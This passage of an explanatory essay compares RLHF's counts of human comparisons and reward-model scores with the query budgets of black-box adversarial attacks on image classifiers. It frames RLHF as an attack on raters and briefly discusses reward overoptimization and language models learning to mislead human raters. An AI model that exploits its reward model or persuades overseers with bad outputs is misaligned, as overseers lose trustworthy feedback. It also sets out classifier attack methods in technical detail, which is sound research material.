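# How many questions reinforcement learning from human feedback asks its raters: counting comparisons, scored samples and optimization pressure

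## How reinforcement learning from human feedback questions its raters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce text that people prefer. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then often on a smaller set of example answers that people wrote. RLHF usually comes next. Raters, who may be paid contractors or ordinary users, judge the model's outputs, and the developers adjust the model to produce more of what the raters liked.

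*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, to train behaviour that a person can recognise but not easily demonstrate. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to general instructions and produced the model InstructGPT.

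Human judgment is slow and expensive, so much of the method is designed to use less of it. Christiano and colleagues wanted behaviour that people prefer "while making as few queries as possible to the human". Security researchers also use the word "queries" for the inputs an attacker submits to a system to fool it, and they too try to keep the number down.

### One prompt, start to finish

In one post from the Reddit data of Stiennon and colleagues, a 20-year-old man says he has his first date tomorrow and plans to cycle to the beach with her, and he asks for tips. His post is the prompt, and the task is to summarize it in fewer than 48 tokens.

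The developers draw two summaries. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens and the program picks among them at random, so a single model can give many different outputs for one prompt. Say that one summary mentions a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring, while the other mentions that this is his first ever date and that they are cycling. A rater reads both and picks the better one, which here means the one that would more faithfully convey the post to somebody who could not read it. That verdict is one comparison. (Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank four to nine outputs at a time and then split each ranking into pairs. Nine ranked outputs give 36 pairs, though nobody made 36 separate decisions, so a count of "comparisons" can mean two rather different things.)

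Next the developers fit a reward model to a large pile of such verdicts. This is a language model with an extra output layer that returns a single number, r, for a prompt and an output. The number has to predict the rater's choice, and the link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical formula for paired contests:

P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

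The predicted probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the gap r(A) − r(B). It is 50% when the gap is 0, 73% when the gap is 1, and 88% when the gap is 2. Christiano and colleagues compared this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who wins.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible. If the model gave a 73% probability to the summary the rater picked, the loss on that comparison is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the rater had picked the other summary, the loss would be about 1.31. Adding 5 to every score would not change the loss, so the zero point is arbitrary. The formula implies that a rater almost never errs when the gap between scores is large, but people misread and misclick. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random.

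Next, the developers train the policy, which is the language model itself. They give it a prompt, it writes an output, and the reward model scores that output. An algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO) in these papers, then adjusts the policy's parameters to make higher-scoring outputs more likely. Each output that the reward model scores is one scored sample. No rater takes part in this stage, and the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for it had no human labels.

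The policy does not receive the bare score. Stiennon and colleagues gave it

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where x is the prompt, y the output, π(y|x) the probability that the policy gives to that output, and π_ref(y|x) the probability under the reference policy, which is the same model before this training began. The constant β sets how much a departure costs. An output that has become much more likely than it used to be pays a penalty. This keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the outputs close to the sort that the reward model met in its own training. Far from those, the scores are guesswork, and a policy that pushes hard enough will find places where the guess is too generous. Researchers call the result overoptimization: the score keeps rising while the quality it stood for stalls or falls.

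Developers can repeat the process by collecting comparisons on the new policy's outputs, refitting the reward model and training further. Christiano and colleagues ran all of these steps at once, and reported that fresh feedback stopped the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Stiennon and colleagues instead worked in large batches. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from models that had not yet been through RLHF. This difference matters when counting comparisons, because those on the new policy's outputs can show the trainer that raters dislike something the reward model scored highly.

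*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), describes two related methods that drop parts of this pipeline. Direct preference optimization trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, so there is no separate reward model to query. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the rater with an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

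### Black-box attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning system gets it wrong. For example, a small change to a photograph's pixels can make an image classifier label it "bus" instead of "tiger cat". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), sorts these attacks by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the model's internals. In a black-box attack, the attacker can submit inputs and observe the answers, but knows little or nothing else. A query is one input together with its answer, and the query budget is the number of queries the attacker may make.

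(Usage varies. The research nonprofit FAR.AI, in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), reserves "black box" for attackers without even query access and calls query access "gray box". NIST's sense is the one that fits here.)

How much an attacker learns from a query depends heavily on what the target returns. In a score-based attack, the target returns a number. If the classifier returns "tiger cat, 0.83" and then "tiger cat, 0.81" after the attacker brightens one patch, the attacker has learned which way to change the image. In a decision-based attack, the target returns only "tiger cat" both times, and the attacker has learned very little. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) addresses this by starting with an image that the classifier already gets wrong. The search takes small random steps toward the original photograph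 and keeps a step only if the classifier is still wrong. Near the boundary between right and wrong classifications, even a label without a score is informative.

Another way to attack a target that returns only its decisions is to build a surrogate, a local model that imitates the target. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) did this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, where they call the surrogate a "substitute". They had the target label a small set of inputs and trained a local model on those labels. They then used that model to generate new inputs in the directions where its output was changing, and had the target label those too. After several rounds, they used their full access to the local model's internals to craft adversarial examples, which they submitted to the target. The attack works only to the extent that the examples transfer, meaning that inputs that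 fool the copy also fool the original. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) notes that transfer is harder when the attacker wants one particular wrong label.

### RLHF as an attack on raters

Researchers working on attacks and on AI safety have both noted that the surrogate attack has nearly the same structure as RLHF. *RIPRAG* (2025), which attacks question-answering systems that look up documents, takes its central idea from RLHF because RLHF already learns from human evaluation without access to the evaluator's inner workings. According to the FAR.AI essay, when an overseer's feedback is the training signal, exploiting the overseer is part of the training objective, and the "adversary" may be just an ordinary optimization algorithm.

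| | Surrogate attack on a classifier | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The person or program searching for inputs | The trainer: developers and their optimization algorithm |
| Target | The classifier | The raters |
| Query | One input | Two outputs for the same prompt |
| Answer | A label | Which output is better |
| Surrogate | The local copy | The reward model |
| Search on the surrogate | Crafting inputs with full access to the copy | Training the policy on scored samples |
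| Result | Inputs that the classifier gets wrong | A policy whose outputs raters prefer |

RLHF has two layers of queries. In the outer layer, raters give only decisions, each of which takes human time. In the inner layer, the reward model outputs a numerical score, which takes a little computation. PPO uses only this score, even though the trainer owns the reward model and could inspect its internals, so the inner search resembles a score-based black-box attack on a system that the attacker built.

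The match is loose in several places, most of all in purpose, since an attacker wants errors and the trainer usually wants good answers. The formal difference is smaller than one might expect. Brendel and colleagues note in a footnote that an input counts as "adversarial" if it meets whatever criterion the attacker set, even if the model's decision is correct. Here the criterion is that raters prefer the output, which can be true of both an excellent summary and a persuasive bad one.

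Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards: what the developers want, such as a correct answer; what raters approve, given limited time and ordinary human biases; and the score the policy trains on. Misleading the raters means raising the second without the first, which Wen and colleagues stress that developers do not intend. It is harder than fooling the reward model, because the attack has to transfer to raters whose verdicts the policy never receives directly. Raters can reject an output that only the reward model scores highly, if someone shows it to them.

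RLHF's raters also cooperate with the trainer, whereas someone attacking a commercial classifier cannot coach it. Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers. The trainer also starts with some information about the raters' judgments, because the language model has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing before the first comparison. Brendel and colleagues use their queries on one image at a time, while RLHF uses them to train a policy that will answer prompts no rater has ever judged, so dividing comparisons by "successes" gives no obvious equivalent of queries per adversarial image.

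### KL divergence, nats and best-of-n

Attackers on image classifiers typically try to keep the altered image close to the original. The nearest thing in RLHF is the penalty on departing from the reference policy, and the distance it limits is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For one prompt,

KL = Σ π(y|x) · ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where the sum runs over every possible output y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

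Suppose only two summaries are possible, and the reference policy gives each half the time. If the trained policy gives the first 90% of the time, its divergence from the reference policy is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.529 − 0.161, which is about 0.37 nats. If a trained policy instead always gives one output that the reference policy would give once in a thousand tries, the divergence is ln 1000, about 6.9 nats. Each additional nat means the output is about 2.7 times rarer under the reference policy.

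Papers normally average the KL divergence over many prompts. They may also report it per token, in which case 0.05 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 200-token answer. The penalty in the reward formula uses ln[π/π_ref] for a single output, and the average of that term over outputs drawn from the trained policy is the KL divergence.

Best-of-n is a simpler way to push outputs toward a high score, and it needs no further training. One draws n outputs from the reference policy, has the reward model score each, and keeps the highest. The kept outputs also follow a different distribution from the reference policy's, and the KL divergence between the two, in nats, can be estimated from n alone. Both n and KL divergence therefore express optimization pressure, meaning how strongly the process selects for a high score. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses KL divergence as the amount of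 optimization applied.

KL is a flawed measure of optimization pressure, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) explain in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A policy can change in ways that increase KL without affecting the score, while a tiny, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal. They conclude that KL should not be used to compare different optimization methods.

### Three quantities and one working term

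Reinforcement learning from human feedback can be measured in comparisons, scored samples and nats. Only comparisons are queries to people, and the datasets contain tens of thousands of them or more (Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832). Scored samples are queries to the reward model, which stands in for the raters. A trainer can collect millions of them without learning anything new about the raters, because the reward model's scores come from its earlier training and the comparisons it has already been fitted to. Nats measure how far the policy has moved, not the number of queries, and with a heavy penalty a very long run of scored samples may barely move it.

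A raw count of comparisons is also a poor measure of how well the trainer used them. Two methods might each use 5,000 comparisons, one choosing its pairs carefully and the other at random, and end up with policies of quite different quality. This text uses "effective query budget", its own term rather than an established one, for the number of comparisons that a stated baseline method would need to get the same result. If random choice needs 20,000 comparisons to match what the careful method achieves with 5,000, the careful method's effective query budget is 20,000 relative to random choice. The figure is meaningful only with a named baseline and a stated way to measure "the same result". If the baseline can't match the result with any number of comparisons, the effective query budget has no finite value.

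## Human comparisons and scored samples in published training runs

Five papers from 2017 to 2023 contain enough numbers to set the comparisons people answered beside the samples scored only by the reward model. Three of them, already discussed, cover the game-playing agents of Christiano and colleagues, the Reddit summarizer of Stiennon and colleagues, and InstructGPT, the instruction-following model of Ouyang and colleagues. The other two cover chat assistants. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a research model at the AI company Anthropic, and *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes Llama 2-Chat, which Meta released to the public.

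| Run | Year | Comparisons | Who labelled | Scored samples | Scored samples per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | 2017 | 5,500 per game | Contractors | 50 million timesteps per game | About 9,100 (about 360 if a clip is the unit) |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | 64,832 | Contractors from Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge | 1 million | About 15 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, InstructGPT | 2022 | 33,000 rankings, or 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs | About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI | 256,000 | About 8 per ranking, 0.2 to 1.3 per pair |
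| Bai and colleagues | 2022 | About 162,000 | Crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk and Upwork | 506,000 if each prompt served once | About 3 |
| Touvron and colleagues, Llama 2-Chat | 2023 | 1,418,091 | Human annotators | 102,400 to 204,800 in PPO, with rejection sampling on top | 0.07 to 0.14 in PPO |

The Atari agents closely match the common picture of RLHF, in which a reward model trained on far fewer human labels scores millions of samples, and the summarizer roughly matches it. In the PPO stage of Llama 2-Chat, however, people made between 7 and 14 comparisons for every output that the reward model scored. From the first row of the table to the last, the number of comparisons grew about 260-fold, while the number of samples scored in the reinforcement learning stage fell.

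Some of the growth in comparisons comes from differences in the runs' breadth. Christiano and colleagues needed 5,500 comparisons to train a policy to play one game, and they collected a new set for each of their seven games. Meta's 1.4 million comparisons had to cover whatever a person might type into a chatbot. The figures also depend on what is counted, in some cases changing by a factor of ten.

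### Where the picture holds

In the Atari experiments, a contractor watched two clips of under two seconds each and picked the one in which better things happened. Each answer took 3 to 5 seconds on average, and no run needed more than about five hours of human time. The agent played 50 million timesteps, and the reward model scored each one. A clip lasts 25 timesteps, so 5,500 pairs of clips cover at most 275,000 timesteps, or 0.55% of the total.

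A timestep is not much like a summary, though, because the rater judges a clip of 25 timesteps as a whole, and the formula that predicts the rater's judgment adds up the timesteps' scores. If each clip counts as one sample, the agent produced 2 million scored samples and the ratio drops from about 9,100 to about 360. That is still by far the largest ratio in the table.

Christiano and colleagues also calculated the cost of computation and human labels. A day of training on a rented machine with one graphics processor cost about $25, and the labels for one game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. They argued that, with the two costs so close, further savings on labels were already reaching diminishing returns. The ratio of timesteps to human answers therefore depends partly on prices, since it makes sense to use thousands of timesteps per answer when answers are expensive and simulated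 timesteps are nearly free.

Generating and scoring samples became much slower once the policy was a large language model. The Atari agent processed nearly 600 timesteps a second on a single machine. For the largest Llama 2 model, one PPO iteration of 512 outputs took about 330 seconds, or roughly 1.6 outputs a second, on much more hardware. The reward model that scores each output is also a large language model, whereas the Atari reward model was a network with four small convolutional layers.

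Stiennon and colleagues trained a summarizer with PPO for 1 million episodes. In each episode, the policy wrote one summary and the reward model scored it once, at the end. Raters never saw most of these summaries. The training data included 64,832 human comparisons, so the reward model scored about 15 summaries per comparison. About 273,000 Reddit posts were available as prompts, so the policy summarized each post between three and four times on average.

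### Where it fails

Touvron and colleagues collected 1,418,091 comparisons in weekly batches. For each one, an annotator wrote a prompt, read responses from two versions of the model, and chose one. PPO training used 512 outputs per iteration for 200 to 400 iterations, or 102,400 to 204,800 scored samples per model. They trained models of four sizes this way (7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters), for a total of about 410,000 to 819,000 scored samples, well below the number of comparisons.

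PPO was the smaller part of the optimization, however. Touvron and colleagues used rejection sampling instead for the first several versions of the model. They drew K outputs for each prompt from the latest model, scored all K with the reward model, and trained the model further on the highest-scoring one, which is best-of-n followed by a training step. Later they ran rejection sampling first and then PPO.

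In rejection sampling, each prompt requires K scored samples rather than one, so a round's total is K times the number of prompts. The scored samples would equal the comparisons in number at about 142,000 prompts if K were 10, or about 14,000 if K were 100. Both values are plausible, since Touvron and colleagues plotted how the best score rises for up to 100 samples per prompt. The claim that Llama 2's training used fewer scored samples than comparisons is therefore safe only for PPO.

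(Only the 70-billion-parameter model did its own rejection sampling. The smaller ones trained on the outputs it had selected, so those scored samples served several policies at once.)

InstructGPT's total of scored samples was also modest. The reward model scored 256,000 policy outputs, roughly eight for each of about 31,000 prompts. Human raters ranked outputs for about 33,000 prompts. Whether there were more scores than human labels depends on how one converts each ranking into comparisons.

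Bai and colleagues collected their comparisons in three tranches:

- 44,000 on helpfulness and 42,000 on harmlessness, with outputs from their starting model;
- 52,000 on helpfulness and 2,000 on harmlessness, with outputs that an early reward model had picked as the best of several;
- 22,000 on helpfulness, with outputs from models that had been through RLHF.

The sum is 162,000. For reinforcement learning they took 137,000 prompts from the first two tranches and had a language model write another 369,000, after showing it about ten good human-written ones each time. That makes 506,000 prompts, and the policy learned about as efficiently from the machine-written prompts as from the human ones. If the policy answered each prompt once, the reward model scored 506,000 outputs, or about 3 per comparison. Dividing by the 140,000 comparisons in the first two tranches, where the human-written prompts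 came from, gives 3.6. (A robustness test that split the comparisons in half used shorter runs, of around 200,000 scored samples.)

Nearly three quarters of the policy's prompts were machine-written, and the reward model scored the replies by predicting how a rater would have judged them.

### What counts as a comparison

#### Rankings

A ranking of K outputs yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four outputs and 36 for nine. InstructGPT's roughly 33,000 rankings, each of four to nine outputs, therefore yield between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. Its 256,000 scored samples amount to 7.7 per ranking, or 0.2 to 1.3 per pair.

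Neither way of counting is quite right. The pairs are not independent, because preferring A to B and B to C implies preferring A to C. Sorting nine outputs by comparing two at a time takes at least 19 decisions to guarantee the right order, since nine outputs have 362,880 possible orders and 18 yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 262,144. So 36 pairs is about twice the number of decisions the rater had to make.

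The dependence between pairs also affected training. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset and treated them as independent comparisons, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, because each output appeared in as many as eight pairs. To avoid this, they put all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step.

Dialogue creates a milder version of the same problem. In Bai and colleagues' data, a rater chats with the model and chooses between two replies at every turn, and a typical conversation contains about four comparisons. Their 162,000 comparisons come from roughly 40,000 conversations, and the later choices in each conversation share its opening turns.

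#### Ties and faint preferences

These projects varied in how they handled cases where a rater saw little difference between the outputs.

Christiano and colleagues counted each tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded only the pairs that the rater could not judge. Stiennon and colleagues had raters mark their confidence on a nine-point scale, and kept the unsure verdicts because dropping them made the reward model worse. InstructGPT's developers dropped ties. Bai and colleagues kept a comparison only if the rater's preference was stronger than the weakest one available.

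Touvron and colleagues required raters to choose one response in every comparison and grade how much better it was, with "negligibly better/ unsure" as the lowest grade. They kept the comparisons that received this grade, on which the reward models for helpfulness and safety predicted the rater's choice only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They excluded safety comparisons in which the rater had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.

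So Meta's count of 1.4 million includes verdicts that Anthropic would have discarded, and Anthropic's raters answered more questions than its count of 162,000 suggests. Anthropic's stricter rule seems wrong for counting a query budget, because a classifier that returns "unsure" has still used up one of the attacker's queries.

#### Several verdicts, several totals

Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one judgment per pair so that they could cover as many pairs as possible, but they drew 10 to 20% of each rater's questions from a shared pool to check agreement between raters. The total number of comparisons therefore depends on whether a shared pair is counted once or once for each rater who judged it.

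This may be part of the reason their dataset has three published sizes. Stiennon and colleagues reported 64,832 comparisons. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the summarization pipeline in the open for *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* and trained their reward models on a training split of 92,858. Touvron and colleagues list the same dataset at 176,625. The largest figure probably includes the evaluation data that came with the release, but that would not account for the gap between the other two. For the summarizer, that gives 15, 11 or 6 scored samples per comparison, depending on which total is used.

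The published counts agree more closely for the Anthropic data. Touvron and colleagues list 122,387 helpfulness and 43,966 harmlessness comparisons, or 166,353 in all, which is within 3% of the total obtained by adding the parts Bai and colleagues report.

#### Verdicts on the finished model

The totals in the table are meant to exclude the comparisons that developers collect to check whether training worked. In the Llama 2-Chat evaluations, three raters judged each of about 4,000 prompts, so testing one model against another could use about 12,000 judgments. That is a small number beside Llama 2-Chat's 1.4 million training comparisons, but more than twice as many as Christiano and colleagues budgeted for an Atari game.

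These judgments also affect which models are released. Touvron and colleagues chose among candidate models mostly by reward-model score, then checked the major versions with human raters. Judgments used to choose a model count as queries, just as an attacker who tries several adversarial images on a target and keeps the one that works has used a query for each. Bai and colleagues also added their comparisons between models to the training data, so the same comparisons served both evaluation and training.

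### What counts as a scored sample

PPO can train on the same batch of outputs more than once. Stiennon and colleagues made four passes over each batch, and Bai and colleagues made one, two or four depending on the experiment. Counting samples by training step would therefore give 4 million for the summarizer, although the reward model scored only 1 million summaries. The extra passes let the model learn more from existing scores without new queries.

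A single output may need more than one score. Touvron and colleagues trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness. They used the safety score if the prompt looked risky or that score was low, and the helpfulness score otherwise, so an ordinary output passed through both models. Christiano and colleagues averaged the scores of three reward models at every timestep.

A project's total is also larger than that of any one policy. InstructGPT's developers used one reward model to train policies of three sizes, each with and without a mixture of ordinary web text. At 256,000 outputs each, the six policies produced about 1.5 million scored samples from one set of rankings. Stiennon and colleagues list six PPO policies. If all of them ran for the full million episodes, the project scored 6 million summaries, about 93 per comparison. The single run is the relevant figure for how strongly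 the released model was optimized against its reward model, while the project total is relevant to how much use a developer got out of its labels.

The table's largest omission is the scoring used to choose which outputs to show the raters. In the second tranche of Bai and colleagues' data, raters compared responses already selected by best-of-n sampling, most often with n = 16. If both responses in each of the 54,000 comparisons were selected this way, each from its own 16 outputs, the reward model scored about 1.7 million outputs to prepare the comparisons, more than three times the 506,000 in the table. This scoring happened before the main reinforcement learning run began.

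Stiennon and colleagues did the same on a smaller scale. In 328 of their comparisons, one of the two summaries was the best of 512, so they scored about 168,000 samples for 328 human answers.

These scores do not train the policy, so a count of the PPO stage can reasonably leave them out, but they are part of the search. The second tranche of Bai and colleagues works like a surrogate attack, with the reward model as the local copy and crowdworkers as the target. When these scores are counted, Anthropic's assistant does fit the pattern of millions of scored samples on far fewer labels.

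### Repeated rounds

In all five projects, raters judged at least some outputs from policies already trained with RLHF, so "the number of comparisons" is a running total over more than one round. Stiennon and colleagues trained each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. They report 10,790 comparisons for the first model, 41,914 for the second, 47,145 for the third and about 64,700 for the last (the individual entries add up to 64,709, slightly under the published 64,832).

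Few of the questions in the running total concerned the final policy. In the Atari experiments, the first 500 of the 5,500 comparisons showed clips from an untrained agent, and the remaining 91% showed the agent as it was learning. In the simulated-robot tasks, which used 700 comparisons each, 75% showed the agent as it was learning. In the summarization data, 14,680 comparisons, or about 23%, include an output from a policy trained by PPO. None include the final policies, because those trained on the reward model that the comparisons produced. In Bai and colleagues' data, 22,000 of the 162,000 comparisons, or about 14%, belong to the batch that included outputs from RLHF models.

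Other comparisons included only one output from a policy, or none. In about 28,000 of the summarization comparisons, or 44%, one of the two summaries was the Reddit user's own. These comparisons help the reward model learn what a good summary looks like, but they are much less useful for finding out whether raters would accept what the policy is now producing.

For their harmlessness comparisons, Bai and colleagues asked raters to provoke the model and choose the more harmful reply at each turn, so that the conversation would keep getting worse. This was good for discovering bad behaviour, but raters rarely saw two good ways of handling a harmful request. Bai and colleagues think this is partly why some of their policies learned crude refusals, or told users to seek therapy at the slightest sign of displeasure.

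Developers can also discard old comparisons. In the Atari runs, which used 5,500 queries in total, the reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 comparisons at any time. This was meant to give enough weight to the newest ones, which reflected what the agent was currently doing.

Training in rounds also complicates counting the scored samples. Touvron and colleagues trained five successive RLHF versions, and early on they trained each one only on outputs sampled from the version before. The third version was worse than its predecessors at some things, such as writing lines that rhyme. After that they also included the best outputs from all the earlier versions, so a sample that a reward model scored in the first round could still affect the policy in the last.

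### Labels that hired raters did not give

The table counts human verdicts that the developers collected themselves. Most of the projects drew on other sorts too.

Christiano and colleagues repeated their experiments with a program in place of the rater, which chose whichever clip had earned more points in the game. These synthetic labels take no rater time and are never mistaken, so they serve as a baseline for human labels. On most Atari games, human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer. In those last cases, the 5,500 human comparisons have an effective query budget of about 3,300 synthetic labels. On the simulated robots, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient.

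There were exceptions in both directions. On the game Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to watch. On the driving game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the true score because the raters gave credit for any progress toward overtaking another car, while the game gives points only for passing it.

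Some of the comparisons in published training runs come from votes on public forums. Touvron and colleagues list seven open datasets alongside their own. The largest, with 1,038,480 comparisons, pairs answers from the question site Stack Exchange, and a Stanford dataset of Reddit comments adds another 74,882. In both, readers' votes determine which text is preferred, and no rater compared the two directly. Together they make up about 38% of the roughly 2.9 million comparisons in the list. A smaller set of 33,139 is synthetic, although the whole list is labelled human preference data.

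Both assistants' reward models were trained on these labels. Meta trained the helpfulness reward model for Llama 2-Chat on all of its own helpfulness comparisons plus a share of the open datasets. Bai and colleagues trained their reward models first on comparisons made from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, then on the 162,000 from their crowdworkers. Forum votes are free to the trainer, and the voters don't know they are answering a query, but their votes still provide some information about what people approve of. Training therefore used more information about human preferences than either assistant's official comparison count implies.

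### The runs without counts

All five runs in the table are more than three years old, and they reveal little about the budgets behind the most widely used products, even those from the same companies. OpenAI's published figures are for the summarizer and InstructGPT, and Anthropic's 162,000 comparisons are for a research assistant. Touvron and colleagues wrote that the makers of ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Claude had tuned them heavily to human preferences, that this step could require costly annotation, and that it was often neither transparent nor easy to reproduce.

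Bai and colleagues, who worked at one of those companies, made a similar complaint. They released their helpfulness data, promised to release their harmlessness data, and noted that few other alignment researchers seemed to be doing the same. They wrote that a company might justify secrecy by saying that its comparisons come from its users, whose privacy it has to protect. That would be a reason to withhold the conversations, but it is hard to see how it would apply to the total number of comparisons.

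## Query budgets of black-box attacks on machine-learning systems

Researchers who attack image classifiers nearly always publish their query counts, because a lower count is a large part of a new attack's contribution. The counts range from one query per image to several million. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the classifier returns, which wrong label the attacker wants, and how much of the image the attacker may change.

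Most of the experiments below use ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and start from a photograph that the classifier labels correctly. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a wrong label that the attacker chose in advance, which is much harder.

A photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 colour values, each between 0 and 1. Some experiments set a per-value limit, which is the most that any single value may change. A limit of 0.05 allows a change of about 13 of the 255 brightness steps. Others measure the Euclidean distance between the original and the altered image, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two measures give very different numbers, since changing every value by 0.05 gives a Euclidean distance of about 26.

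### Attacks that see scores

In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) attacked the image classifier Inception-v3 by measuring slopes. They queried it with one colour value raised slightly, then with the same value lowered slightly, and the difference between the two scores showed which way to move that value. At two queries per value, measuring the slope for every value in the photograph takes 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of such steps. So they searched over a coarse 32-by-32 grid of changes, enlarged to fit the photograph, which left 3,072 values to adjust, and they updated 128 of those at a time.

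With a cap of 1,500 rounds, or 384,000 queries per photograph, the attack produced a wrong label on 88.9% of 150 photographs, at an average distance of 1.20 from the originals. A targeted attack then used a photograph of a bagel on which the capped attack had failed. It aimed for the label "grand piano", to which the classifier gave a probability of 0.0006%, and first succeeded after about 3.9 million queries.

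*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* describes a cheaper way to estimate slopes, which borrows a technique called natural evolution strategies (NES). It moves all the colour values at once. The attacker adds a random noise pattern δ to the image x, submits the result, and does the same with the pattern subtracted. After n such queries the estimated slope is

(1/σn) · Σ δᵢ · F(x + σδᵢ)

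where F is the score of the label the attacker wants and σ sets the strength of the noise. Patterns that raised the score count for more in the sum. In targeted attacks on 1,000 photographs, with a per-value limit of 0.05, this succeeded 99.2% of the time with a median of 11,550 queries. Earlier attacks of this kind had needed on the order of millions.

(Queries to a commercial classifier cost money too. The same paper quotes a price of $2.40 or more per 1,000 predictions for one image filter, about a quarter of a cent each. The comparisons for an Atari game cost Christiano and colleagues about two thirds of a cent each at the minimum wage.)

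*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses no slopes. It first covers the photograph in vertical stripes that push every value up or down by the full limit. It then repeatedly recolours a square at a random position, keeping the change only if it shrinks the classifier's lead for the correct label. The squares get smaller as the search continues. In untargeted attacks on 1,000 photographs, with a per-value limit of 0.05 and a cap of 10,000 queries, it failed on 0.3% of photographs for Inception-v3 and needed a median of 24 queries on the rest. For ResNet-50, another standard classifier, it never failed and the median was 11. For a third classifier the median was 1, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half the photographs.

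Most of this reduction in queries comes from knowing what image classifiers are sensitive to. When Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced the squares with scattered pixels of random sign and the stripes with plain noise, the average number of queries on ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 393.

Averages like these leave out failures, so an attack that fails on the hard photographs looks more efficient than it is. With a Euclidean limit of 5 on Inception-v3, Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries and failed on 7.1% of photographs, while another attack, SimBA, averaged 651 and failed on 35.5%. On the photographs where every attack in the comparison succeeded, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647.

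### Attacks that see only the label

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes score-based attacks as generally stronger than decision-based ones. A decision-based attacker sees just the predicted label, which is informative only near the boundary between two classes, so the attacker has to find that boundary and stay close to it.

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues, the random walk described earlier, used about 1.2 million predictions per photograph on ResNet-50 before it stopped making progress. DeepFool, a white-box attack, needed 7 predictions and 37 gradient calculations on the same task. But the Boundary Attack has no fixed limit on the change to the image and keeps making that change smaller, and most of the visible improvement comes early. In one targeted example, about 10,000 queries produced an image that people would plainly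 see as a cat but the classifier still labelled a Dalmatian.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright's *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) makes better use of each label. It starts with an image that already gets a wrong label and blends it with the original, using binary search to land almost exactly on the boundary. It then tries about 100 small random changes (more in later rounds) and records which ones keep the wrong label. Averaging the results gives a direction away from the correct class. The attack takes a step in that direction, searches back to the boundary and repeats.

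In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, the median photograph needed changes of up to 0.057 per value after 1,000 queries, 0.017 after 5,000 and 0.007 after 20,000. The Boundary Attack still needed changes of up to 0.030 after 20,000. Targeted attacks progressed much more slowly, with a median of 0.091 after 20,000 queries.

At a change of about 0.05 on ResNet-50, HopSkipJump, which doesn't use scores, needed around 1,000 queries for the median photograph, while Square Attack, which does, needed 11. This suggests that attacking without scores takes roughly 100 times as many queries, though the two attacks were tested on different photographs.

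The paper that introduced the NES attack compares three levels of access to a classifier under the same rules. Its targeted attack needed a median of 11,550 queries when the classifier returned every score, 49,624 when it returned only the top label's score, and 2.7 million, about 230 times the first figure, when it returned only the top label. The label-only attack estimated a score by submitting many noisy copies of an image and counting how often the target label came back, so each estimate took a batch of queries.

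Getting a yes or no in place of a number is probably the smaller part of the problem. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, worked out how much a label-only attacker learns at the boundary. One query there can show whether the boundary is nearer or farther in a slightly different direction. After q such queries in an image with d colour values, the estimated slope captures on average

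(1/d) · (2(q − 1)/π + 1)

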